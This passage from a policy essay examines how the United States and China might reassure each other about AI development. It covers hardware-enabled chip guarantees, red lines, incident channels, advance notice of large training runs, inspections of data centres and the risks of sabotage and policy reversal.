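Some engineers want to use the chips themselves to enforce a promise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip whose owner can place it under rules that can't be removed for a set period, which others can verify. This would bind the owner without relying on voters. The chip could also confirm that it had followed the rules up to a certain date and reveal nothing else.

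The chip would still have to recognise forbidden work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that automatic checks could flag permitted work and miss forbidden work. A wrongly accused company might refuse to reveal what it was doing, and a cheat could keep adjusting a forbidden program until it passed. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop.

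Beijing already suspects American chips of containing backdoors, and this scheme would require it to trust the data those chips report about themselves. Joint design or inspection of the chips might help, though export controls exist partly to keep the best designs away from China.

Patell and Guest also describe a stranger idea, based on a reducible cost. The United States would put many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival's sovereignty, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is far outside normal policy, and Washington has spent four years trying to keep such chips from foreign users it does not trust.

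### Words and channels

When Xi and Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give anything up, and the statement provided no way to check compliance, so it gave China little evidence about American aims.

The agreement was still a useful precedent, because the two governments agreed on one danger at a meeting where Xi also objected to American chip controls. Xiao draws the lesson that national security concerns need not prevent agreement on matters that affect humanity's future.

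Xiao proposes that each country define "red lines" around the areas in which it cannot cooperate, and stop extending them. Her call to stop extending them is also a complaint about American controls that kept growing. These red lines differ from those in MAIM, where crossing one would invite sabotage. Outside the restricted areas, the countries could exchange safety principles and good practices. Xiao also wants official channels to stay open during a crisis.

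The planned channel for AI incidents would reveal little about what Stargate is for, but it could be useful even if it didn't build trust. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington set up a hotline to Moscow, and it helped even though neither side trusted the other's aims.

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He admits that such promises would not be enough but thinks they could support stronger measures. A Chinese government that believed the American promise would know its data centres were safe from sabotage, but it would know no more about what American laboratories were building, or whether the buildup was meant for self-protection or dominance.

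### Limits that Beijing could test

Jake Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" is still the broadest American justification for export controls. Washington could replace it with a limit, such as keeping China two generations behind or refusing only chips above a fixed level of computing power. Washington could give a new speech without changing its policy, but China could check a published rule against the licences that followed. If Washington refused chips that met its own standard, Beijing would know at once that the stated limit was not the real aim.

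CSET warns that signals sent together can contradict one another. This can undermine a concession such as the offer to sell H200 chips to China. Beijing could hardly take that offer as evidence of goodwill after American officials had talked of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

Separating civilian from military compute would address another source of suspicion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous verification at every declared cluster but adapt it to how sensitive the site is for national security. Inspectors could then examine commercial sites more closely than military ones.

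The obvious weakness is that a state bidding for dominance would do its most important work where inspectors saw least. Washington could cap the size of military clusters, but it could still train a model at a civilian site and copy it to a military one in an afternoon. Separating the sites would do little to reassure Beijing as long as the Pentagon keeps adopting the newest commercial models.

Advance notice of very large training runs looks more promising as a first step. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other before test launches of long-range missiles. A similar warning about a training run would not require foreign inspectors. It would reveal enough to inconvenience a government that wanted to surprise its rivals, while an ordinary company would mainly lose some secrecy about its schedule. In Kydd's terms, it falls between the incident channel, which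 a hostile government would readily accept, and full inspection, which even a peaceful one might fear.

### Secrets, exploitation and successors

Inspections could expose American companies to theft. Washington has complained about distillation, so it would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near American models. Systems that report only whether a site has kept the rules would reduce this danger, but someone must first install and test them.

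Inspectors who visit an American data centre could also learn where its cooling pumps are, which would help them plan sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues favour transparency into data centres to keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable, but MAIM also requires each side to be able to sabotage the other. An American security official would therefore have good reason to ask whether the inspectors were there to make an attack unnecessary or to prepare one. Measuring traffic or power use from outside the building would reveal less.

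Hawks object that China would exploit American restraint. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve American interests by making a ruinous war less likely, and that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning. This reply is strong when the United States gives up only the ability to threaten China's survival. It is weaker for limits on research, because America could lose its lead if China cheated. Small, reversible steps, such as notices that either side can stop sending, limit that loss.

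Beijing would have the opposite worry, that a later president could reverse whatever this one agreed to. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A government's aims can change with its personnel, and overwhelming power might tempt a government to break promises it had made sincerely. The reversals over the H20 have already shown Beijing how quickly American policy can change. The missile treaty that used neutron detectors is no reassurance either, because the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

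Laws are harder to reverse than executive orders, and Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Promises enforced by hardware locks would outlast an election if the locks ran for long enough. A reassurance also need not be permanent. Many Chinese experts expect China to catch up, and if Chinese leaders expect that to happen within a few years, they need to trust Washington only until then.

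Congress would not agree to most of these measures unless China accepted similar checks, and that might be the hardest part. Beijing would need to open sites such as the campus in Inner Mongolia and declare its chips. Many of those chips are smuggled, so an honest declaration would list hardware that Chinese companies obtained in breach of American law. Unless Washington promised not to act on the list, Beijing would have a strong reason to leave those chips out. American inspectors who then found them could mistake an attempt to hide smuggling for a secret bid for dominance.
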